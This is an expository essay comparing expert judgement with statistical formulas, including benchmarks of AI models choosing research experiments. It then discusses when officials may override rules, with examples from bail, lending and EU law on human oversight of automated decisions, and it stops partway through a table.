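Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person, which Grove and Meehl call clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A parole board uses the clinical method when its members read a prisoner's file, discuss it and decide whether he is likely to reoffend. The mechanical method would instead use an equation that adds points for his age and past convictions. In Meehl's original review, after one study was rescored, the formula did at least as well as the people in every comparison.

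The largest later review, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, appeared in 2000 and covered studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had sorted 136 such studies by result:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Experts clearly better | 8 | 6% |

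In the analyses by Grove and colleagues, the formula's share of clear wins ranged from 33% to 47% and the experts' from 6% to 16%, depending on how a clear win was defined.

Experts seldom beat a formula at combining the same facts, but they tie with it so often that the record doesn't show they are bad at predicting. When they tie, the formula is usually the better choice because it costs less. An officer who has learned something that isn't in the model, such as the reason for a low income, is in a different position, which these studies mostly don't test.

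### Adding without fitting

Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 of their graduate students. He used three facts from each student's application: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college had been. The predictions of a formula with weights fitted to past data correlated 0.38 with the ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own opinions correlated 0.19, though Dawes could check these for only 23 students. When he put the three facts on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the correlation was 0.48.

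Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample reflect its accidents as well as the real pattern. According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases for each predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. Different weights can also give similar predictions. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have the same variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80.

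In a 1976 study that Dawes reports, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. His clearest evidence comes from doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

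### A copy that beats the expert

Fitting a formula normally requires known outcomes. Goldberg (1970) showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements instead can be more accurate than the expert. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of the same 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They based each rating on the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced her ratings. He then compared the ratings and the weighted sum with the patients' actual diagnoses.

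Of the psychologists, 86% were less accurate than their own copies. The average correlation with the actual diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the copies. This small gain wasn't an artefact of testing the copies on the cases used to build them. When Goldberg built each copy from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the copies were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

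A formula that copies an expert's judgements is more accurate than the expert because people get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same case differently on another day. Suppose a loan officer applies the bank's 10% cutoff to her own risk estimates. Her method is settled, but her estimates come out three percentage points too low on cheerful days and three too high on gloomy days.

| Applicant | True risk | Her settled estimate | Cheerful day | Gloomy day |
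|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| B | 8% | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 9% | 15% |
| D | 16% | 16% | 13% | 19% |
| E | 14% | 6% | 3% | 9% |

On a cheerful day she wrongly lends to C and E, and on a gloomy day she wrongly refuses B and lends to E. Either way she gets three of the five right. A formula that copies her settled estimates gets four right. It repeats her mistake about E, because it knows nothing that she doesn't, but it has no moods. Her moods add the same amount to her average squared error whatever the size of her settled mistake:

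$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{settled mistake})^2 + 3^2$$

For E, the settled mistake is 8 points, so the average is 64 + 9 = 73, and the copy's is 64.

A copy also loses something. An expert may depart from her usual weighting because she has spotted a meaningful combination of scores, and a weighted sum will miss this. Goldberg separates the two effects with an equation:

$$r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{copy}} = G R_e$$

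Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the true diagnoses. *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the expert's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two sums, and *C* is the correlation between their prediction errors.

The averages in Goldberg's data were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The copy therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the expert, the first term is 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second is about 0.05. The psychologists' inconsistency thus lowered their score by 0.07, slightly more than the 0.05 they gained from insight beyond the weighted sum.

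To test whether a formula modelled on an expert's judgements captures the expert's wisdom, Dawes gave formulas random weights and kept only the direction of each predictor, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour.

| Prediction | Experts | Copies of experts | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
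| Students' grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies or better. The copies mainly kept the experts' choice of predictors and their sense of whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and hardly any skill in weighing them.

### Experts who disagree about the same patient

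The officer judges the same case differently depending on her mood. Experts also disagree with one another, and Goldberg's data allow an estimate of how much, because all 29 psychologists rated the same patients. The correlation between their ratings and the diagnoses ranged from 0.14 for the least accurate psychologist to 0.39 for the most accurate.

Averaging the 29 ratings for each patient gave a correlation of 0.35, well above the typical psychologist's 0.28. Averaging helps only where people differ, so we can use the size of the gain to estimate how much they differed. Given that all the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in the same way, the gain implies that any two psychologists' ratings correlated about 0.6 on average. One psychologist's ratings would then account for only about 40% of the variation in another's, so a patient's diagnosis could depend a good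 deal on who read the questionnaire.

Goldberg found that copying the averaged ratings brought no further improvement, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random variation. A bank could get the same benefit by having several officers assess each application separately, but its salary costs would be higher.

### Bail and the defendants nobody released

In a bail decision, a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home before trial. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues. In simulations, a statistical model that chose whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do either while reducing racial disparities.

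Simulating bail decisions is harder than rescoring old questionnaires, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 who have relatives in the courtroom and jails the 40 who don't. Six of the 60, or 10%, fail to return. A model trained on the records of the released defendants, with no data on relatives, will predict a 10% failure rate for all 100 and recommend releasing them. But if 16 of the 40 would have failed to return, the true rate for the whole group is 22%, and the judge was right to consider the relatives. Banks have the same problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

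Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The model can then select ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 8 of them failed to return to court, compared with 12 of the stricter judge's 80, the model chose better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

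The method works only if the two judges receive similar defendants, and it can't test the release of anyone whom even the lenient judge jailed. A model that predicts missed court dates also leaves out other things a judge may care about, such as a threat to a witness. The study is therefore good evidence that the model would have been better at identifying the riskiest defendants among those whom some judges release, but weaker evidence that it would have made better bail decisions overall.

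### Small rules that fit large caseloads

Manchanda and colleagues asked instead whether judges' decisions already fit simple rules. They studied 21 magistrates in Houston and about 22,000 decisions on whether to release a defendant on a promise to return or to demand money first. For each magistrate, they looked for a decision tree with at most five questions in a row, such as whether the defendant was over a certain age or had earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, a tree matched at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions.

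The 85% figure excludes about 18% of all cases, which the researchers had first set aside because no good tree could explain them. For a magistrate with that share of unexplained cases, 85% of the remainder is only about 70% of the total. Magistrates also demanded money in 82.5% of the cases, so a tree that always predicted a demand for money would have matched most decisions without explaining anything. The better trees also do well on a harder test that gives equal weight to each kind of decision. One magistrate's tree scored 93% on this test, where always predicting a demand for money would score 50%.

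The researchers read the files of 100 unexplained cases. Some contained form errors, and in others the magistrate knew of charges in another county. In the rest, the magistrate had responded to details that the database lacked. For example, two men faced the same charge of family assault, but one assault was much more severe, and only the man charged with the less severe assault went home without paying. Manchanda and colleagues treat such cases as noise in their data, but a defender of judgement would see the two assaults as good examples of why magistrates are needed.

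In Brown's terms, the trees show that magistrates often conform to simple rules, but not that they follow any. The trees also don't show that the decisions were good, because the study didn't look at what defendants did afterwards. Different magistrates conformed to different rules. On pairs of similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have been justified, since the paired cases weren't identical, but that can't easily explain why magistrates agreed so much more with themselves than with their colleagues.

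### Intuition as recognition

None of this fits the common experience that some experts have remarkable intuition. Simon explained such intuition as recognition, much like recognising a friend's face. A familiar cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. His 1973 chess experiments with William Chase support this view. A master who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could put most of the pieces back in place, but did little better than weaker players when the pieces were placed at random. Dawes cites this work to support his own view of expertise, because a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at.

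Recognition will mislead an expert if the cues she has learned don't predict anything. Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people who decide well under pressure in settings such as firefighting and intensive care (McKinsey, *Strategic decisions*). In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the two psychologists agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and she has had a chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that she is right.

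A regular environment can still involve luck. *Expertise*, an online teaching text, classifies both poker and chess as environments with valid cues. A good poker player loses many hands, but better play still wins more often. The text classifies the stock market as an environment without valid cues, since prices should already reflect any public information.

| | Do cues predict outcomes? | Feedback | How far to trust intuition |
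|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | Yes | Within the game | A long way |
| Intensive-care nurse | Often | Within hours or days | Quite far, for familiar emergencies |
| Loan officer | To some extent | After months or years, and only on loans made | Not far, without records of results |
| Stock picker | Hardly at all | Daily, but mostly luck | Hardly at all |

The stock picker gets the most frequent feedback after the chess player, but she can't learn regularities that don't exist. The loan officer has better cues, since income and past payments do predict default, but she learns slowly and never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. The same person can also meet the conditions for one task but not another. The nurse may be quick to spot a patient who is about to get worse, but have no special ability to predict how he will be in a year.

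These conditions explain why Meehl's clinicians did badly without implying that all experts do. They help to decide whether an expert's intuition is reliable, but a formula might still be more accurate. Only a direct comparison can establish which is better.

### AI models that choose experiments

A weighted sum can only combine facts that somebody has already selected. Current language models can also decide what to look for, which Dawes regarded as the experts' special strength. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability in AI research. It set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model, and gave each contestant 40 hours on one powerful chip. The contestant only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI program wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison.

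The 24 human experts had research experience in the relevant fields and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

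The interval is wide because results varied greatly from problem to problem, but even its lower end is above the best human attempts. The experts were still more careful in some respects. The strongest of them first measured how much a result changed when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' solutions or in the human solutions.

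The problems closely met Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since every attempt received a quick and accurate score. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score from two older models. The multiplier of the better model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the other's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. It also doesn't show that people cope better without feedback, because the experts still received their scores.

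Feedback is much slower when choosing which research to pursue, since it may take years to learn whether a proposal was good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree on 77%.

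In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used publications as the standard. They gave models the scientific literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on specific methods.

Meehl's clinicians had to predict an outcome, something that happened to a patient, whereas these models had to predict what researchers would prefer or publish. A model that recognised a good idea most researchers undervalue would score lower on both tests. The results therefore show that current models don't yet share researchers' taste, but they don't show whose taste leads to better research.

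## When an expert is right to override a rule

Meehl, whose 1954 book began the comparisons between experts and formulas, gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate, because the equation leaves out broken legs, which are too rare to have been included.

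The broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula, because the sociologist can check it and almost everyone agrees that it keeps people at home. Meehl doubted that clinicians often have reasons this good. A psychologist who overrides a formula because a patient seemed guarded may have misread him and may also be wrong about what guardedness predicts.

### Five grounds for departing from a rule

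The broken leg is a relevant fact that the formula lacks. People also depart from rules on four other grounds, which call for different responses.

| Ground | Example in lending | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The rule lacks a relevant fact | A low income came from a leave that has ended | Estimate how far the fact changes the risk |
| An input is wrong | The file includes a stranger's missed payments | Correct the file and run the model again |
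| The case is unlike those the rule was built on | All the applicant's credit records are foreign | Look for other evidence |
| The objective is flawed | The model favours people likely to pay late fees | Go to whoever set the objective |
| The result defeats the rule's purpose | A missed payment rules out a customer, but the bank's own computers had failed that day | Work out what the rule-makers would have wanted |

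Models often lack relevant facts. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on their undergraduate subject and grades. The department may reject a history graduate who has since worked as a programmer, because on those two facts she looks like any other history graduate with the same grades.

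Someone who corrects a wrong input is still following the rule. A bank officer who deletes another person's missed payments from an applicant's record and runs the model again is applying the bank's rule properly. Such errors can be hard to spot when staff interpret the questions differently. *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) examined the points system that Nebraska's probation officers use when deciding whether to detain a young person before a hearing. Officers and others who worked with it described confusion about how to score some items.

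A case may also be unlike those the model was built on. Cen and Raghavan mention an algorithm trained on American criminal cases and used in Britain, and a medical condition that appears only once in the training data. This is a reason to distrust the model's output, but not to believe the opposite. If a bank's model has never processed foreign credit records, its estimate of 14% could be too high or too low, and the officer may have no experience of such records either. She would do better to ask the applicant's previous bank for a reference than to reverse the decision.

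A flawed objective raises the question of who may change it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes homelessness services whose policy puts the most vulnerable household first, while managers judge caseworkers by whether households stay housed. Suppose a place in transitional housing would raise a more vulnerable household's chance of staying housed from 10% to 20%, and a less vulnerable household's from 40% to 80%. The policy gives the place to the first household, though the second would gain four times as much. A caseworker who gives it to the second is replacing the policy's aim with another, rather than correcting an error in how the policy ranks vulnerability. Her objection applies to every such pair, so she should take it to the people who set the policy, unless they have authorised her to balance the two aims.

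When a rule has a sound aim but fails to serve it in a particular case, Aristotle calls the correction equity, which means deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had foreseen the case. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he attributes such cases to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. He compares an equitable decision to the lead ruler that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone. But the person deciding isn't free to pursue her own aims. The bank's directors presumably didn't mean to punish customers for the bank's own computer failure, so an officer who ignores that missed payment serves their purpose.

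Nobody can search every file for all five grounds, and Cen and Raghavan argue that the effort should depend on the possible harm. They hold that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, so a decision-maker must take appropriate care to rule out that possibility before applying the rule. Where the harm could be severe, she should start by presuming that the person is an exception. The right guarantees consideration but does not guarantee a favourable decision. Cen and Raghavan cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender and the offence. They add that a widely used hiring algorithm that underrates someone may exclude her from many jobs, whereas human recruiters make more varied mistakes.

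### Counting right and wrong reversals

Even a good ground can lead to a wrong decision, so an organisation also needs to know whether its experts' overrides help on the whole. For yes-or-no decisions the test is simple, because reversing a wrong output makes it right and reversing a right output makes it wrong. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and an expert reverses 80 of its outputs. If *r* of her reversals are right, she gains *r* correct decisions and loses 80 − *r*:

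$$\text{correct decisions} = 900 + r - (80 - r) = 820 + 2r$$

Suppose a model would get 900 yes-or-no decisions right on its own, and an expert reverses 80 of its decisions. If 30 of her reversals are right and 50 are wrong, the number of correct decisions falls to 880. If 50 are right, it rises to 920. She breaks even at 40, so overrides improve accuracy when more than half of them are right.

An expert can pass this test even if she is less accurate than the model overall. Suppose she would get 800 cases right by herself, compared with the model's 900. They would disagree in 260 cases, and she would be right in 80 of them and the model in 180. If she reversed the model every time she disagreed, she would get 900 + 80 − 180 = 800 right, the same as without it. But suppose that in 80 of the 260 disagreements she can name a specific fact that the model lacks, and that she is right in 50 of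 these. If she reversed only those 80 outputs, she would get 900 + 50 − 30 = 920 right. In the other 180 disagreements she would be right only 30 times, so she should follow the model.

An expert who is less accurate than an algorithm must be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree, so her disagreement alone isn't a sufficient reason to override it. But *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert may do much worse than an algorithm and still respond to something that never appears in the data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes looking for this extra information among cases that the algorithm can't tell apart. If two patients have identical X-rays, an algorithm that uses only X-rays must give them the same prediction, but a physician who has examined both may be able to tell which of them is ill. A hospital could use physicians' opinions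 in the groups of cases where they have proved informative, and rely on the algorithm elsewhere.

The same test shows how strong a reason has to be. If the model is right 90% of the time and nothing marks this case as close, the odds are nine to one that its output is correct. A fact justifies reversing that output only if it is more than nine times as common in cases the model gets wrong as in cases it gets right. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an impression that someone is reliable probably doesn't. In a close case, where the model's output is barely better than a guess, much weaker evidence is enough.

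How often real overrides pass the test is a separate question. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that people often override the algorithm and that some judges outperform it.

### When one mistake costs nine times as much

The accuracy test counts all mistakes equally, but a default costs the bank nine times what a repaid loan earns. Since the bank breaks even at a 10% risk of default, approving applicants the model rejected pays only if more than 90% of them repay. Suppose an officer approves 80 rejected applicants and 60 of them repay. She was right three times out of four, which easily passes the accuracy test, but the bank earns 60,000 on the good loans and loses 180,000 on the bad ones. It would have made a profit only if at least 73 had repaid.

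Overriding the model to reject an applicant requires far less accuracy than overriding it to accept one. If the officer turns down 80 applicants whom the model accepted, and 10 of them would have defaulted, she saves the bank 90,000 and costs it 70,000 in lost profit. The bank gains 20,000 even though she was wrong about 70 people, but this calculation leaves out the harm to those 70.

For a single applicant, the officer can use her own estimate of the risk. At 14%, lending to the applicant back from parental leave has an expected loss of 400. If the fact that the leave has ended lowers the risk to 6%, the expected value is

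$$0.94 \times 1{,}000 - 0.06 \times 9{,}000 = 400$$

The expected loss of 400 has become an expected gain of 400, so she should lend. The fact makes this much difference only if, among applicants to whom the model gives a 14% chance of default, a recently ended leave is about two and a half times as common in those who repay as in those who default.

### Counting the same fact twice

The 6% is correct only if the 14% doesn't already reflect the applicant's return to work. Suppose the bank's software reads salary payments from current accounts. It might have put the risk at 29% during the leave and cut it to 14% when the salary resumed. An officer who applies the same reduction again will arrive at 6% and expect the bank to gain 400. But the risk is still 14%, and the bank can expect to lose 400.

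Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, mathematically model this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. A person makes it by treating an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a physician might add a test result to an AI recommendation that already takes the result into account. In their model, a person who makes this mistake still benefits from the AI's recommendation if little of the evidence overlaps. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without it, though a strong enough one improves them. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

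Trained professionals make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists ignored the overlap between the predictions and their own information, and gave the predictions too little weight.

A loan officer who checks only the list of inputs can still double count a fact, because the model may capture it through other inputs. For example, a scoring model with no field for job security may still reflect it through years of regular deposits. The officer needs to know whether applicants with secure jobs repay more often than other applicants with the same score. The bank can check this in its records of past loans.

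Before the Supreme Court made the U.S. federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, a judge who wanted to leave the prescribed range generally had to find a circumstance "not adequately taken into consideration" when the guidelines were written. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which wrote them, observed that it could in principle rule out a ground for departure by stating that it had already considered that ground adequately. This would keep judges from counting a factor twice if the commission had weighed it properly, but would make them repeat the commission's mistake if it had not.

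### Why keep to a rule that gives the wrong answer

Even if the officer's fact is true, she has counted it only once and her sums favour lending, there is still a case for making her follow the rule. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer sets it out in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991).

Schauer describes rules as generalisations that fit their purposes imperfectly. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it. If an official may ignore the age limit whenever it conflicts with its purpose, she is deciding for herself who is responsible enough to drive, and the limit is only a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule works as a rule only if it gives people a reason to comply even when it produces the wrong result. This directly challenges Aristotle's idea of equity, in which a fair judge sets the law aside in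 exactly those cases.

People often defend such strictness because it makes decisions predictable. An applicant who knows the bank's requirements can tell whether it is worth applying. Schauer thinks this benefit is sometimes real but often overstated. Strict rules can also protect equal treatment, because discretion tends to favour people who explain themselves well or whom the official likes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) mentions research in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities in pretrial detention.

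Schauer relies more on the risk of error. Officials who may depart from a rule when it is wrong will also depart from it when they mistakenly think it is wrong. If following a rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand and trying to get every case right leads to ten, he asks why it would be immoral to prefer the six. Each of the six may look absurd, and a critic can always ask why nobody stopped it. The expert whose reversals left 880 decisions correct could similarly defend herself by pointing to the 30 mistakes she corrected, even though she introduced 50 new ones.

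Schauer's argument about power applies even to officials who seldom make mistakes. A police officer who lacks the court order she needs to tap a suspect's phone might reasonably conclude that a tap would prevent dangerous crimes and that nobody would abuse it. Schauer grants that tapping the phone might be morally best, but he would still be reluctant to let her make the exception, because the rule assigns that decision to somebody else. A limit on what a bank officer may lend on her own signature has a similar function, though much less is at stake.

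The officer may reply that it is irrational to do what she believes is worse. Schauer accepts this for the sake of argument, but answers that it can be just as rational for the designer of the system to stop her, because the designer expects some officers to be confidently mistaken and can't tell in advance which ones. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority. Alexander and Sherwin, in *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, see a moral problem here because they think such a system deceives the people it governs about how it works. A bank could avoid the deception by telling its officers that they will sometimes be right and must follow the rule anyway, though some of them might then be less willing to obey.

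Schauer suggests two penalties that could keep people to the rules. An institution could punish every breach, including those that turn out well, but he expects people to find that hard to accept. Or it could punish only the breaches that turn out badly, severely enough that officials depart from a rule only when they are almost certain. The second scheme would work poorly in lending if the bank judged each override by whether the borrower repaid. An officer who ignored a correct estimate of a 14% chance of default would escape punishment 86% of the time, while one who rightly lent to a borrower with a 6% chance of default would still be punished 6% of the time.

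Schauer doesn't conclude that judges should always follow rules. He thinks American law mostly treats rules as presumptions, which a judge follows unless there is a very strong reason not to. One might object that the judge can't know whether such a reason exists without examining the whole case afresh, which would defeat the point of a presumption. Schauer tentatively answers that a quick look is enough. The judge applies the rule unless that look reveals something too obvious to ignore, as a broken leg would be.

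A bank could put a number on the presumption. If its officers typically underestimate risk by three percentage points, it could let them approve a rejected applicant only when their own estimate is below 7%, instead of the usual 10%. The applicant at 6% would still get the loan, but one at 8% wouldn't, even though the officer's estimate favours lending. For this to work as a presumption in Schauer's sense, the officer mustn't relax the 7% limit when she feels especially sure about an applicant, because the margin is there to protect against officers who feel sure and are wrong.

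### Narrow grounds, written reasons and a second reviewer

Institutions that allow overrides often restrict the grounds for them. On a screening form from the Maryland Department of Juvenile Services, staff who depart from the recommendation on whether to detain a young person choose from listed reasons, such as the youth's marginal involvement in the offence. They can also tick "other" if they specify the reason. That option lets staff act on a rare but decisive fact that nobody thought to list, but it also makes the list less effective at limiting their discretion.

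If officials must give written reasons for overriding a rule, others can check whether they treat like cases alike. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a judge under the original federal sentencing system could depart from the guidelines in an atypical case but had to specify the reasons. A bank that keeps such records can check whether a loan officer who excused one applicant's parental leave failed to excuse another's.

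The Maryland form also has a space for a supervisor's approval, and there is some evidence that this kind of review helps. *An Impact Evaluation of Three Strategies Created to Reduce Disproportionate Minority Contact* (Rodriguez and Eells, 2013) found that requiring supervisors to approve overrides in Maricopa County, Arizona, reduced the effect of ethnicity on discretionary detentions of Latino and Native American youth, but disparities in court outcomes remained.

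Requiring approval for overrides doesn't necessarily keep them rare. In Nebraska, where a supervisor must approve each one, Hamilton and colleagues counted overrides in 2,258 of 5,604 cases (40%). They found that the points system predicted too poorly to meet the usual standards and advised the state to develop a new one. Many of the overrides may therefore have been sensible, and a rate this high means the rule itself needs review.

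Another way to limit overrides is to ration them. Pokharel and colleagues work out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides over a set period. Suppose she has one override for two weeks. In each week there is a 50% chance that the rule already gives the best decision, a 25% chance that an override would gain 2 units of welfare and a 25% chance that it would gain 10. If she saves the override for the second week, the expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3. So in the first week she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. Rationing encourages people to save overrides for the cases that matter most, but it makes the outcome depend partly on timing. Two families with the same claim may get different decisions because one of them applied after the override had been used.

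### When the same exception keeps coming back

If officers keep overriding a rule for the same reason, the people in charge of the rule should usually revise it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2005) allowed judges to depart from the guidelines partly for this reason. According to the manual, no single set of guidelines could foresee the vast range of human conduct, but a permanent commission could monitor when judges departed, study their reasons and improve the guidelines over many years.

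Revising the rule also helps people whose circumstances no official noticed. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants each year have just returned from parental leave, and officers discover this in 50 cases. Adding a question about parental leave to the application form would identify the other 150. People with authority over the rule would also have approved the change, which answers Schauer's objection about power.

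The overrides can provide evidence for revising the model. If the bank's officers have lent to 50 people back from leave whom the model rejected, the bank can check whether those loans were repaid. But the officers may have picked the most promising applicants, which would make the whole group look safer than it is.

Some exceptions are too rare to be worth a rule. The designers of a formula that predicts cinema visits would need thousands of cases to measure the effect of a broken leg, and the next exception would probably be something else. Parental leave is common enough for the bank to measure its effect. Once the bank adds it to the model, an officer can no longer cite an ended leave as a reason to override the score, because the score will already reflect it.

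## What people do with the power to override automated systems

European law often gives people the right to have a human check what software decides about them. The best-known provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her rights, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

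In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score is itself a decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

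The case concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning suggests that an officer's signature does little to make a decision human if she nearly always follows the score. It also gives lenders an incentive to override often, whether or not the overrides are any good, because frequent overrides are evidence that a lender doesn't draw strongly on the score.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights organisation EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March, a draft from the member states' governments appeared to have dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own until February 2027. Until the two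 agree on a new law, the text that the court interpreted remains in force.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular case, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Cobalt, reports that the rules will apply to standalone systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

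The AI Act uses the term "automation bias" for relying too much on software. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility between the makers and users of a system in a way that doesn't match the causes of the bias. For instance, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time its officer has for each file.

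### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, of rejecting correct outputs because they come from a machine. Reducing one mistake can increase the other. For example, suppose four reviewers each check the same 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 900 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs reversed | Right outputs reversed | Correct decisions |
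|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |
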